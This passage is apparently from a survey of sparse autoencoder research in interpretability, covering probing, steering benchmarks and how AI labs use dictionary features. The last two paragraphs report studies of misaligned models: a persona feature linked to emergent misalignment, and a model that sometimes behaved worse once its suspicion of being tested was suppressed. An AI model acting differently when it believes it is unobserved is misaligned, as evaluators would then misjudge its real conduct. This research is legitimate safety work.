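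These comparisons are strong evidence that a dictionary is not the best tool for detecting a known concept, but weaker evidence about whether its features are real. An ordinary probe can use everything in h, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It is also trained for a single concept, while a dictionary has to represent every concept at once. If absorption has stopped the "animal" entry from activating on elephants, a probe for animals can still learn to include them.

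Kenny Peng and colleagues offer a different defence in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already suspect that the concept is there. With a dictionary, they can find candidate concepts that nobody had thought to look for, then test them with other methods. This use is more modest than providing a complete list of features, and the negative comparisons do not count against it.

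### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to the activation vector, or fixing a dictionary entry at a chosen value, while the network runs. In the best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues fixed an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction can affect behaviour in the expected way, but not that the network normally uses it for this purpose, because the intervention pushed the activations far outside their usual range.

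*AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a common benchmark and found that simply asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked best, while sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Dana Arad and colleagues replied the same year that many dictionary entries detect a concept in the input well but have little effect on the output. When they chose entries by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods that use labelled examples. Their results answer much of the practical criticism, but they also mean that an entry's label, which usually describes the inputs that activate it, does not reliably predict the effect of changing the entry.

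### How laboratories use the features

AI companies now use dictionary features mostly to investigate particular behaviours. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI studied why a model trained to give bad answers in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. They compared the activity of dictionary entries before and after this training and found an entry associated with toxic characters in text. Strengthening it in the original model produced the bad behaviour, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced it. These results are better evidence that the entry affects the behaviour than a label would be. This use fits the defence by Peng and colleagues, since the researchers did not know in advance which concept to look for.

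Anthropic used dictionary features in 2025 to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. Researchers suppressed directions related to this suspicion to see whether the model would behave worse when it did not seem to recognise the test, and in some cases it did. Such an experiment needs only a few directions that have the intended effect and few side effects, not a complete dictionary. Google DeepMind still publishes dictionaries for others to study. It released a new collection for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, nine months after lowering the priority of its own research on the method.
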